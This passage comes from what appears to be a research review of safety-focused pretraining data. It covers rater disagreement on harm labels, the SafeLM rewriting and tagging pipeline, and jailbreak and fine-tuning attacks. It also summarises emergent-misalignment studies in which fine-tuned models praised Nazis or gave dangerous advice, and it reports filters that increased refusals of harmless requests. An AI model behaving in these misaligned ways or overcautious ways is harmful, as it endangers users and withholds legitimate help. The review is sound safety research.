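They then rewrote the instructions for one task, identifying texts about an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Having seen the texts before may explain part of the gain, but the labels from several language models, which had no memory of the first round, also matched theirs much more closely. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions, including Qwen 2.5-7B, which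 Maini and colleagues used to score pages for SafeLM.

### Mixed documents

A memoir of addiction might describe the pleasure of the first few months in one chapter and the damage in the next ten. Raters who interpret every sentence the same way can still disagree about the book because they give the chapter on pleasure different weight. The students who rescored pages for *HarmURLBench* had similar trouble with pages that warned against an act but contained operational detail.

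Raters agree more easily on shorter passages. For *Calpric* (2020), crowd workers labelled three privacy policies as whole documents, as paragraphs or as short segments. They agreed significantly less on whole documents, because they often disagreed about where a relevant passage began and ended. Splitting the memoir the same way would probably raise agreement too but make the labels less accurate. Raters who saw only the happy chapter might all label it endorsement, which would be wrong for the book as a whole.

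### Differences in judgement

Some disagreements would remain even with full context and clear instructions. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric, but their intraclass correlations ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On one part of the rubric, they agreed less than chance would produce, which suggests opposing views more than careless scoring. In interviews, they described different clinical approaches, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural background.

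Two people rating a drug service's leaflet might agree on what it contains and who it is for, but disagree about whether its frank advice condones drug use.

Personal experience also affects ratings. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. Annotators agreed much more on physical harm than on pity, where kappa was only 0.09.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

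Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that researchers should decide in advance how to treat differences between raters. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one written rule whatever they think of it. In descriptive labelling, they give their own views so that researchers can study how those views vary.

To illustrate the contrast, the team randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

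| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition worked no better than asking for personal opinions. SafeLM's rubric, which tells labellers to consider context and tone without explaining how, might have the same weakness if people used it.

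A developer who wants a filter to keep court reports and overdose leaflets already has a rule in mind, so prescriptive labelling is usually the better choice. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule needs rewriting. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. But whoever chooses the rule may overlook the views of people it affects.

Under descriptive labelling, each page would have a distribution of votes. If 6 of 20 raters thought a page endorsed drug use, the developer might show it to the model less often instead of removing it. However, Röttger and colleagues warn that capturing a representative range of views can require dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. The developer would also still need a rule for how many votes justify removing a page.

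High agreement under prescriptive labelling may only show that the raters were trained well. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting a keyword is easy to repeat but usually fails to measure the intended concept. Forcing every unclear text into one category can likewise raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

Raters can agree with each other but produce poor labels if the rule they follow is flawed. The guidelines in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) exempt posts that are "merely talking about drugs" but include posts that mention buying or selling them. Raters could apply this rule almost perfectly and still flag a history of the opioid epidemic because it describes illegal sales. Developers need reasonable agreement, since a classifier cannot learn much from inconsistent labels, but they also need to check whether the rule gives sensible results,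 perhaps by asking drug workers and court reporters to review a sample of the labels.

### Which remedies work?

Detailed guidelines have the best evidence for reducing disagreement, because Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned people to them. The evidence for other remedies is weaker and comes mostly from material unrelated to drugs, violence or weapons.

Splitting a judgment into separate yes/no questions may reduce disagreement. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), two annotators judged the quality of web-development work in 50 cases and agreed significantly more when they could refer to a series of yes/no tests. The gain may be smaller for framing, because it is easier to check whether a button works than whether a writer recommends a drug.

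The order of separate questions can also affect raters' answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first, but 39.3% if a question about offensive language came first. A developer who asks separately about endorsement and operational detail should at least keep the order fixed, and preferably test both orders on a sample.

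Raters who mark the passage behind a score may choose different words. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged how one sentence related to another. Even among those who chose the same label, agreement on the highlighted words was low (alpha of 0.25 to 0.31). Some annotators also highlighted the same words but chose different labels.

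Explanations raised agreement among raters looking for undisclosed advertising on social media in *Closing the Loop* (2023). Alpha, the measure of agreement, was about 16% higher for raters who saw explanations generated with ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because raters who read the same explanation may agree just by following it.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) proposes asking raters to find examples that the instructions leave unclear. The person in charge then labels these borderline cases and adds them to the instructions. On some of the study's tasks, the majority of nine workers chose the wrong label for ambiguous examples, so extra votes would not have solved the problem.

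*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a study in which people used a group's past decisions as precedents when making new ones. In four of the five groups tested, their decisions matched the group's own judgements 16 to 23 percentage points more often. This is better evidence than a rise in agreement alone, because it compares the decisions with an outside standard. A rubric for web pages could include, as precedents, a court report that quotes abuse, a frank overdose leaflet and a novel with a working recipe in its dialogue.

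In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguish ambiguity, where individual raters are unsure, from disagreement, where raters give different answers. They tested a remedy for each using online comments rated for toxicity. Extra context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth of cases, and guidelines written after group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth. Part of these reductions may be regression to the mean, since extreme cases usually look less extreme when people rate them again.

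Adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, so it seems better to look up a page's author, site and date when raters say they need them than to attach that information to every page.

**Subject experts.** Two medical professionals labelled online posts for *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024). They could see earlier posts and metadata, and they wrote reasons for their decisions. Their kappa was 0.77 after a second phase of labelling. They agreed much more than the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, but they were assigning posts to defined categories, whereas the psychiatrists were rating the safety and quality of advice. Experts are probably most useful when the rubric asks for specialist knowledge, such as whether a drug combination is dangerous, but they can't be expected to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

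*VeriTrail* (2025) gave annotators an "uncertain" option when they checked factual claims, and agreement was lower on the claims they marked. The option therefore helps find difficult cases, but it doesn't resolve them. If a developer drops the pages that raters mark as uncertain, measured agreement will rise, but the classifier won't be trained on some of the pages that would help it most.

Recording every rater's vote can produce a better classifier, though it does not reduce disagreement. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) cites a 2017 finding that classifiers detected toxicity better when trained on the share of annotators who called a post toxic than on the majority label.

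### Asking raters to describe intent

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether classifiers improve when people write down what a user wants before judging whether the request is harmful. Their raters labelled prompts that users might send to a chatbot, not web pages.

The prompts came from WildGuardMix, an existing safety collection. The team chose prompts that a group of classifiers had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. About 70% were adversarial, which often means they disguised a request as fiction or research.

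Six university students first labelled 30 prompts together as a trial, and the team then finalised the guidelines. For each prompt, the students wrote one sentence about the user's goal, based only on the text. They were told to ignore any trick used to disguise the goal. They then chose one of four labels: completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful. They could also flag a prompt that was too unclear or that they didn't want to label. The team removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations, mostly because of these flags, which left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

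More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts. After the team reduced the four labels to safe and harmful, kappa was 0.55, which is moderate agreement on prompts chosen for their difficulty. Most disagreements on the original four-label scale were between neighbouring labels. The students' labels matched those in WildGuardMix for only 72.5% of prompts. The students judged 15.2% harmful where the old label was safe, and 12.3% safe where the old label was harmful.

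To test the effect on classifiers, the team had a large model write explanations of the labels and trained a smaller model on them. With the original WildGuardMix labels, the smaller model's average F1 was 0.800. Using the students' labels instead raised it to 0.811, and adding the students' sentences about intent raised it to 0.822. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model rewarded only for correct labels and format scored 0.818, while one also rewarded for describing the intent accurately scored 0.836.

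These gains are small, but they suggest that the sentences contained useful information beyond the label. They don't show that writing the sentences made the students agree more, because no comparison group labelled the prompts without writing them.

The method would need changes for web pages, because a prompt has one user who wants something from the chatbot, while a page has a writer with one purpose and readers with many others. A sentence stating what the writer wants readers to believe or do might help raters agree on endorsement. It would help them much less with operational detail, since someone writing a weapons manual may only want to explain some chemistry.

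### Do model raters remove the problem?

A language model is usually consistent with itself. The nine models tested for *Jagged Judges* (2026) changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated a question or altered it in ways that should not have mattered.

Larger changes to the task have a larger effect. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under 12 versions of the task. For example, some versions presented tweets one at a time and others in groups of six, and some asked for a confidence score. Median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same version, 0.76 between versions and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human raters. A developer who tested one model with one prompt would measure only the first of these. The share of tweets counted as hate speech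 ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and the version.

The models' confidence scores did not solve this problem. They were a better measure of how often a model would repeat its answer than of how often people would agree with it.

Models also disagree with each other about framing. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three models rated the stance of 6,858 quotations on a seven-level scale. Pairs of models chose the same level 78% of the time, and alpha was 0.76. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), stance ratings by different models had an average correlation of 0.79 on a sample of 200 texts, compared with 0.77 for ratings by different people. This suggests that replacing several people with several models would leave about as much disagreement.

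When Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models, disagreement among them was about three times as high on texts that had also divided human coders. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the text or the criteria, and using a single model hides the disagreement without resolving it.

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), an analysis of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, shows how agreement with one analyst's reading can be mistaken for accuracy. Two people labelled the stance of 153 items with a kappa of only 0.48. A third analyst settled their 67 disagreements by applying the written rules consistently, and a language model matched the resulting labels with a kappa of 0.89. The model applied the rules much as the analyst did, but this doesn't show that the rules were right.

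Two models may also interpret the same rules differently. The models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) kept 95% to 96% of their decisions when the instructions became more or less detailed. But when two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the same moderation policy.

Consistency also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated and reworded chatbot answers and had six models judge them. Across translations, the models were generally more consistent on violence and other obvious harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Harm-reduction pages also give advice, so a model that judges threats consistently may still be unreliable on an overdose leaflet.

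Taking a majority vote across differently worded prompts can reduce the effect of wording. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, found that this made labels more repeatable. Voting would not correct a mistaken interpretation that all the prompts produced.

Developers can also use disagreement among models to choose pages for people to review. Suppose several models agree that 3% of pages endorse drug use and disagree about another 4%. If the models are right wherever they agree, the true share is between 3% and 7%, and reviewers can find it by checking the disputed pages. Reviewers should check some of the undisputed pages too, because the models may all be making the same mistake.

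## How were the scores used to train models, and with what results?

In the SafeLM project, Maini and colleagues used each page's score to decide how to include it in the training data. They kept pages that scored 0 unchanged and had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as educational text. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. For the final model, they apparently also used unsafe text in its original wording, with a warning tag scattered through it.

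These treatments differ so much that a one-point error can matter a great deal. The rubric would probably give the clinic's overdose leaflet a 3, which would turn it into a lesson about drugs, or a 4, which would turn it into a conversation where someone asks about drugs and the assistant declines to help. That conversation would be almost the opposite of what the clinic wrote. Rewriting works better for the manufacturing note, since a refusal replaces the recipe, but a tagged copy of the original would still contain every step.

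### Rewriting pages as school lessons

Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, although it had been one of the worst models for over-scoring in the team's trials. For each page, the software picked a format at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and child. The paper's introduction mentions 12 prompts and its appendix prints seven, all for middle-school students (roughly ages 11 to 14).

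Maini and colleagues first asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, but the results left out too much. A second prompt added disclaimers, which made the text wordy without restoring the missing points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best. They say this version preserved more facts but don't report how many.

Every sentence also had to be safe when read on its own, with an explanation next to any sensitive idea. This rule has a practical purpose, since a model may later reproduce one sentence without its neighbours. But good writing about harm often breaks it. A historian may state a propagandist's claim in one sentence and refute it in the next, and a fact-checker may quote a rumour in full before correcting it. A rewriting model that follows the rule would remove both the claim and the rumour. The rewritten pages would then contain few harmful statements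 that a writer mentions without endorsing, and a model needs such examples to learn the difference between mentioning and endorsing.

The caption for the Duluth lynching postcard was rewritten as a conversation between a parent and child. The printed extract of the conversation leaves out the place, the year, the number of victims and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs, though the rest may include them. The child also describes people hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

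The souvenirs are probably the most informative detail, because they show how openly people approved of the murders. The parent instead blames racism and "a lack of understanding and respect", which is gentle enough for a child but a weak explanation of a mob killing. The rewritten version does explain that racism was involved, which the caption never says outright.

Technical pages may lose more. A page on treating overdoses needs drug names, amounts and timings, and a court report needs the charges and the evidence. The prompts tell the model to keep the core ideas but also to use a warm tone and simple language, and a small model won't always manage both. Because a casual mention of alcohol is enough for a score of 1, the pipeline also rewrites pages that hardly need it, and applied literally it would rewrite a wine guide as a school lesson.

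### Refusals and moral lessons

For pages that scored 4 or 5, the prompt specified a user whose request contained the problematic elements of the original page. The assistant had to acknowledge the request without judging the person, decline, explain why, and suggest an alternative if there was one. The team replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, so that the model would be trained on refusals in many settings.

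Llama 3.1 8B was then prompted to turn each dialogue into an article in the style of an educational website, focusing on the ethical principle instead of the particular request. A guide to credit-card fraud might therefore become an article about honesty, two steps removed from the original page. Very little of the page's information could remain, so the result is closer to new writing on a theme than to recontextualisation.

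### Tags and safe decoding

The team inserted the warning tag at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. Using 5% gave a lower attack success rate than 3% or 10%.

A model trained on this text learns to predict the tag as it would any other token. If it has learned the pattern well, then before any tag has appeared,

P(tag comes next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × P(unsafe | text so far).

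The probability of the tag is therefore a running estimate of whether the safety scorers would have labeled the text unsafe, and it reproduces their mistakes. If they regularly marked frank advice about drugs as unsafe, the model will assign the tag a high probability when it starts to give such advice.

The decoding method, which the team calls Safe Beam Search or SafeBeam, uses this estimate while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once, extends each with likely next tokens and retains the most probable results. SafeBeam adds a step before the final choice:

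1. Extend each partial answer with several possible next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining answers and repeat.

SafeBeam ranks candidates against each other, so it always keeps half and discards half, even when all of them are harmless or all are dangerous. It can only steer the model towards a safer answer if the candidates already include one, which may be why it works best alongside training on refusals.

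Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Safe Data* that a randomly placed tag can come before the harmful passage it is meant to mark. Their method instead places a safety verdict after each passage. The objection matters most for long documents that mix harmful and harmless passages. If the scorers marked the forty-page history of a massacre as unsafe because of its reprinted manifesto, tags would appear throughout the historian's own explanation.

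### Results after benign fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues ran an ablation, adding the treatments one at a time and testing each model after fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | – |
| Pages that scored 0 only | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
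| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tags and safe decoding | About 8% | About −12 |

The paper says that moral education brings the largest gain, but adding it produced the smallest of the four reductions in the rate. It was the last change to the text, so the model that included it had the lowest rate up to that point. Adding the treatments in a different order might have changed the reduction attributed to each.

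The rise to 43.8% comes from an unusually strict filter. On the classifier test set, the team's scoring method scored at least 35% of pages above 0, and the reference model had scored most of those pages 0. If the training corpus was similar, the filter removed about a third of it, and most of the removed pages were harmless. The result is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a filter that removes only seriously harmful pages.

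The last row changes both the training text and the way the model writes its answers. To show that tags belong in pretraining, the team compared this model with one that had ordinary pretraining and was trained on the tags only during instruction tuning. The second model's attack success rate was about 30%, compared with 8% for the first. But the second model was apparently also not trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which had already lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tags. Much of the gap may therefore be unrelated to when the tags were introduced.

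The benefit also appeared before any instruction tuning. When the team gave models the beginning of a harmful text to complete, the attack success rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. The benefit is therefore less likely to be an accident of the later fine-tuning.

### Did the scores produce the gains?

The ablation is good evidence that the combined changes made a small model more robust to benign fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence about the scores' own effect, because each treatment also changed several other things.

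Rewriting changed the style of the text from ordinary web prose to patient explanation. The text also now came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had been through its own safety training, and some of its learned behaviour may have carried over. The refusal dialogues resemble behaviour that scores well on the safety tests, so they might improve results regardless of which pages they came from. The mixture of tokens changed too, but it is hard to tell how much web text remained, because the figure for synthetic text is 100 billion tokens in the abstract and 300 billion elsewhere in the paper.

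Maini and colleagues did not test whether choosing pages by framing makes a model safer than choosing them by subject. A direct test would train one model on pages that a keyword list had selected by subject and another on pages that a framing-aware classifier had labelled toxic. Both would get the same number of rewritten pages, refusals and articles. If the two models were equally safe, the framing labels would have added little. Even a clear benefit from their scores would be weak evidence that framing labels help, because their rubric mostly measures subject and severity.

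### Capability and unnecessary refusals

Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks hardly changed, although Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks a serious loss of knowledge. Accuracy was 42.8% with raw data, 42.7% with score-0 pages only, 43.5% after adding rewritten pages and 42.9% after adding refusals and moral education.

Some of the benchmarks were too hard for models of this size, so they could not reveal a loss. Scores on CommonsenseQA, which has five answer choices per question, were between 18.8% and 20.9%, about what guessing would produce. Scores on MMLU, which has four, were only two to four points above guessing. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell from 35.2% with raw data to 33.3% with all the changes to the text. None of the nine benchmarks focuses on the subjects that the pipeline rewrote, such as lynching or overdose, where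 a simplified version would do the most damage.

To check for unnecessary refusals, the team gave the models 300 harmless requests that sounded controversial or harmful, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer helped or refused. The section on this test reports no loss of helpfulness, but the paper's introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". The average could also hide refusals on particular subjects. For example, a model that answers most controversial questions might still refuse to say which drugs are dangerous together.

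### Stronger attacks

Li and colleagues later tested the released SafeLM model against harder attacks. It complied with almost no direct harmful requests, but it often complied when the attacker wrote the first few characters of a harmful answer or added an optimised string of characters to the request.

The team then fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose above 75% for both SafeLM and a conventionally pretrained model, and SafeLM's rate stayed above 60% even with safe decoding. The two models had different pretraining and post-training, so comparing them doesn't measure the exact benefit of SafeLM's methods. But the results suggest that a model's safety after fine-tuning on mathematics problems is a poor guide to its safety after someone deliberately fine-tunes it to be harmful.

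### A cleaner test of removal

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used the SafeLM classifier on about 500 million documents and counted any score of 3 or more as harmful. These harmful documents contained 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the total, a far smaller share than SafeLM's score-0 filter removed.

To test filtering, the team trained two 3-billion-parameter models on identical batches. One learned from every document, while the training procedure ignored the other's predictions on harmful documents, so it never learned to reproduce them. Both then had the same post-training. This design rules out data order and replacement text as causes of any difference between the models, although the filtered model still processed the harmful documents.

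Other models in the study were trained on documents with short comments inserted. A larger language model wrote the comments in the first person, judging the preceding text against a list of principles. All the models trained with comments resisted attacks better than both the filtered and unfiltered models. This fits the SafeLM finding that adding explanation helps more than removing text, and here the comments were added without changing the original text.

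The scores played a limited part in this success. Minder and colleagues added comments to every document that scored 3 or more and to a random sample of lower-scoring documents with the same total number of tokens, so the classifier selected only half of the commented text. As with SafeLM, some of the benefit may come from the model that wrote the comments.

### When should the treatments begin?

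SafeLM used its treatments from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), several of whom were on the SafeLM team, tested later starts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model received the treatments from the beginning, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. The second and third read only safe text until then, and a fourth read only safe text throughout.

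The best starting point depended on how the models produced their answers.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This agrees with the 43.8% in the SafeLM ablation but doesn't independently confirm it, because the team used the same scores, datasets and model design.

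Starting early may help SafeBeam because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe pages more easily using the internal activity of models that had started early, especially those trained with tags. GPT-4o-mini labeled the pages for that test using a safety rubric, probably SafeLM's. If so, the models may have learned to distinguish pages by their subject more than by how they treat it.

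Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of the treated text is confounded with its amount. A model that starts on it 60% of the way through training sees only 240 billion tokens of it, compared with 600 billion for a model that starts at once. The researchers reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of treated text. That shows that more isn't always better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when the model starts seeing it.

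Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by training an early and a late model on the same text and comments. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining gave at least as much resistance to attacks as adding them throughout. The early model was better at following the written principles and at choosing safe actions in moral dilemmas. Its advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one. Both studies suggest that resistance to attacks doesn't require treatment from the first token, though other kinds of good behaviour may benefit from it.

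Starting treatment earlier gave better capability results. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 12.7% for the model treated from the beginning, 10.0% and 5.8% for those treated after 20% and 60%, and 6.0% for the model that read only safe text. The lower scores show the loss of knowledge that the SafeLM benchmarks did not. But SafeLM's models, with a very similar design, scored above 33% on TriviaQA, so the two studies probably ran the test differently.

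### Choosing data by its effect on the model

Reddy and colleagues compared the SafeLM rubric, which scores how a text reads to a judge, with a method that estimates how training on each example would affect a model. They used Tulu 3, a collection of instruction-following examples, so their results concern fine-tuning, not pretraining on web pages.

Their method compares examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each example would adjust the model's parameters. The team computed a compressed gradient for each Tulu 3 example and for 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of the unsafe answers. They processed the whole collection in about an hour on eight GPUs by using only the last four layers of a small model.

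The table gives attack success rates with optimised strings of characters. Both filters removed 20% of the examples.

| Model | Unfiltered | SafeLM rubric | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Gradient selection was better in every model. It also gave the lowest rates, 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points below unfiltered training, against a second attack in which the conversation moves toward a harmful goal over several turns. The rubric filter increased refusals of harmless requests in three of the four models by about 4 to 8 points, although those figures varied a good deal between training runs.

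The 20% cutoff puts the rubric at a disadvantage, since most of the data removed using it at that cutoff had probably scored 0. At smaller cutoffs, the two methods gave similar results. On the smaller Llama model, the attack success rate was 1.3 points lower with gradients than with the rubric, whether the team removed 5% or 10% of the data. That difference is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

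The rubric therefore seems to have run out of harmful-looking examples to remove, while the gradient method kept finding harmless-looking ones that were useful to remove. In one mathematics collection, Python error messages were 1.71 times as common among the examples the gradient method removed as among those it kept. In another, it tended to remove arithmetic told as a story and keep problems set out in algebra. Reddy and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that such examples weaken safety and that these patterns are only suggestive.

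A rubric for framing would not flag a failed Python program. If such programs also make models less safe in pretraining, even perfect labels for endorsement and operational detail would miss some of the text that does harm. However, Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful material, so a rubric should flag more in ordinary web pages.

### What a current model's developers disclose

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for a publicly downloadable model with about 500 billion parameters. The company removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, along with sensitive personal information and not-safe-for-work text. It plans to add detection tailored to individual harms in future training. The report's description of these safety filters doesn't mention framing, rewriting or how much text was removed. Most of the safety training came after pretraining.

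This is one company's account, and other developers may do more than they publish. But it shows how much other filters can affect sensitive pages. Reflection AI began with about 101 trillion tokens of English web text outside mathematics, code and science. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, and quality filters cut that to 6.7 trillion. The quality filters could easily remove a careful page about suicide before its framing made any difference.

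The company seems aware of this risk. It tested its quality classifier on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written documents about taboo subjects. Its classifier had an AUC of 0.91, and the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier had 0.52. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. The set also included other kinds of difficult pages, so these figures don't measure performance on taboo subjects alone. But SafeLM took most of its web text from FineWeb-Edu, whose filtering may have removed some careful pages on difficult subjects before anyone scored the text for safety.

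## Does the framing of a text change what a model learns from it?

SafeLM's results cannot show whether framing matters, because rewriting a page changed much more than its framing. Several other experiments kept the harmful material the same, or nearly the same, and changed the words around it. Framing made a large difference in some and little or none in others. Most of these experiments tested fine-tuning or text in a prompt, which takes much less compute than testing pretraining.

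### Insecure code with an innocent explanation

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) extends an experiment that Betley and others published in 2025. The original team fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

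The team also made an educational version of the data. The assistant's answers were the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The team suggested that the request explained the bad code without assuming malice. This is probably the clearest evidence that framing matters, because the code was the same in both versions.

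Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the educational experiment with different test questions. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 and asked each one eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. With ordinary wording, almost no answers were misaligned. When a note around the question said that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% were. One such answer was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the note alone did not cause the misalignment. The educational framing therefore seems to have confined the bad behaviour in GPT-4.1 to prompts that resembled the training data. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned even with the note.

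Mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones had a similar effect, which matters for pretraining because harmful pages are always a small part of a corpus. Models fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation looked well behaved on standard questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues told them to format their answers as Python text, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

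Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, achieved much the same result as the educational request by starting every training example with a single sentence telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. They removed the sentence for testing. Broad misbehaviour almost disappeared on three datasets, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour that each dataset taught, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues found similar patterns in models trained on the educational version.

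The line's meaning mattered, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked and a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that when the line already makes bad behaviour more likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. They illustrate this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When a line saying that the model always spoke Spanish preceded these answers in training, the model later answered in English, but often still in capitals.

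### The same answers as demonstrations or documents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested framing in prompts, without any training. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers with reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. One prompt presented the answers as demonstrations of how an assistant had replied to users, and another presented the same words as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects.

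The share of misaligned answers was higher with demonstrations than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for the financial advice and 31.6 points for the sports advice. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of harmful answers that the team tried for each subject. It remained when they left out every question that touched on money, physical risk, medical safety or crime. People who judged a sample of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one found the same pattern.

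Labelling the same question-and-answer pairs as bad examples, or as cases involving other people, produced no misaligned answers, so the layout was not the cause. Telling Gemini to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate of misaligned answers for financial advice from 0% to 68.0%, but the same instruction had no effect when the documents gave safe advice. Gemini's misaligned answers therefore required both harmful content and some cue to continue it. The gap was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5.

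This result may not carry over to pretraining, where a model learns by predicting the next token, whether the words come from a manifesto or from a historian quoting one. A frame that leads a finished model to treat a passage as evidence doesn't change that training task.

Developers can change the training method itself. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes one that lets a model read toxic passages without learning to produce them. One version leaves the toxic tokens out of the training signal, and another penalises the model for predicting them. Applying the penalty to possibly toxic text slightly degraded the model, so the experiments applied it only to definitely toxic text. The method depends on accurate labels but not on how the original writer framed the passage.

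### Warnings attached to code

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on framing. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on clean code mixed with one kind of extra material. The model then had to write ordinary functions, such as database queries, that a programmer could write safely or unsafely.

| Extra training material | Answers containing insecure code |
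|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with explicit warnings | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings did not stop the model from learning the insecure code, but it is less certain whether they had any effect. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test prompts for each condition. If so, the model wrote insecure code in 25 answers when trained without the warnings and in 23 when trained with them. Enkhbayar correctly reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but then describes the two kinds of training data as equivalent, which the result does not show.

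A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. With 30 prompts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warnings runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 14. To show that the two rates were within 10 points of each other, Enkhbayar would have needed roughly 270 prompts per group, assuming both true rates were about 80%.

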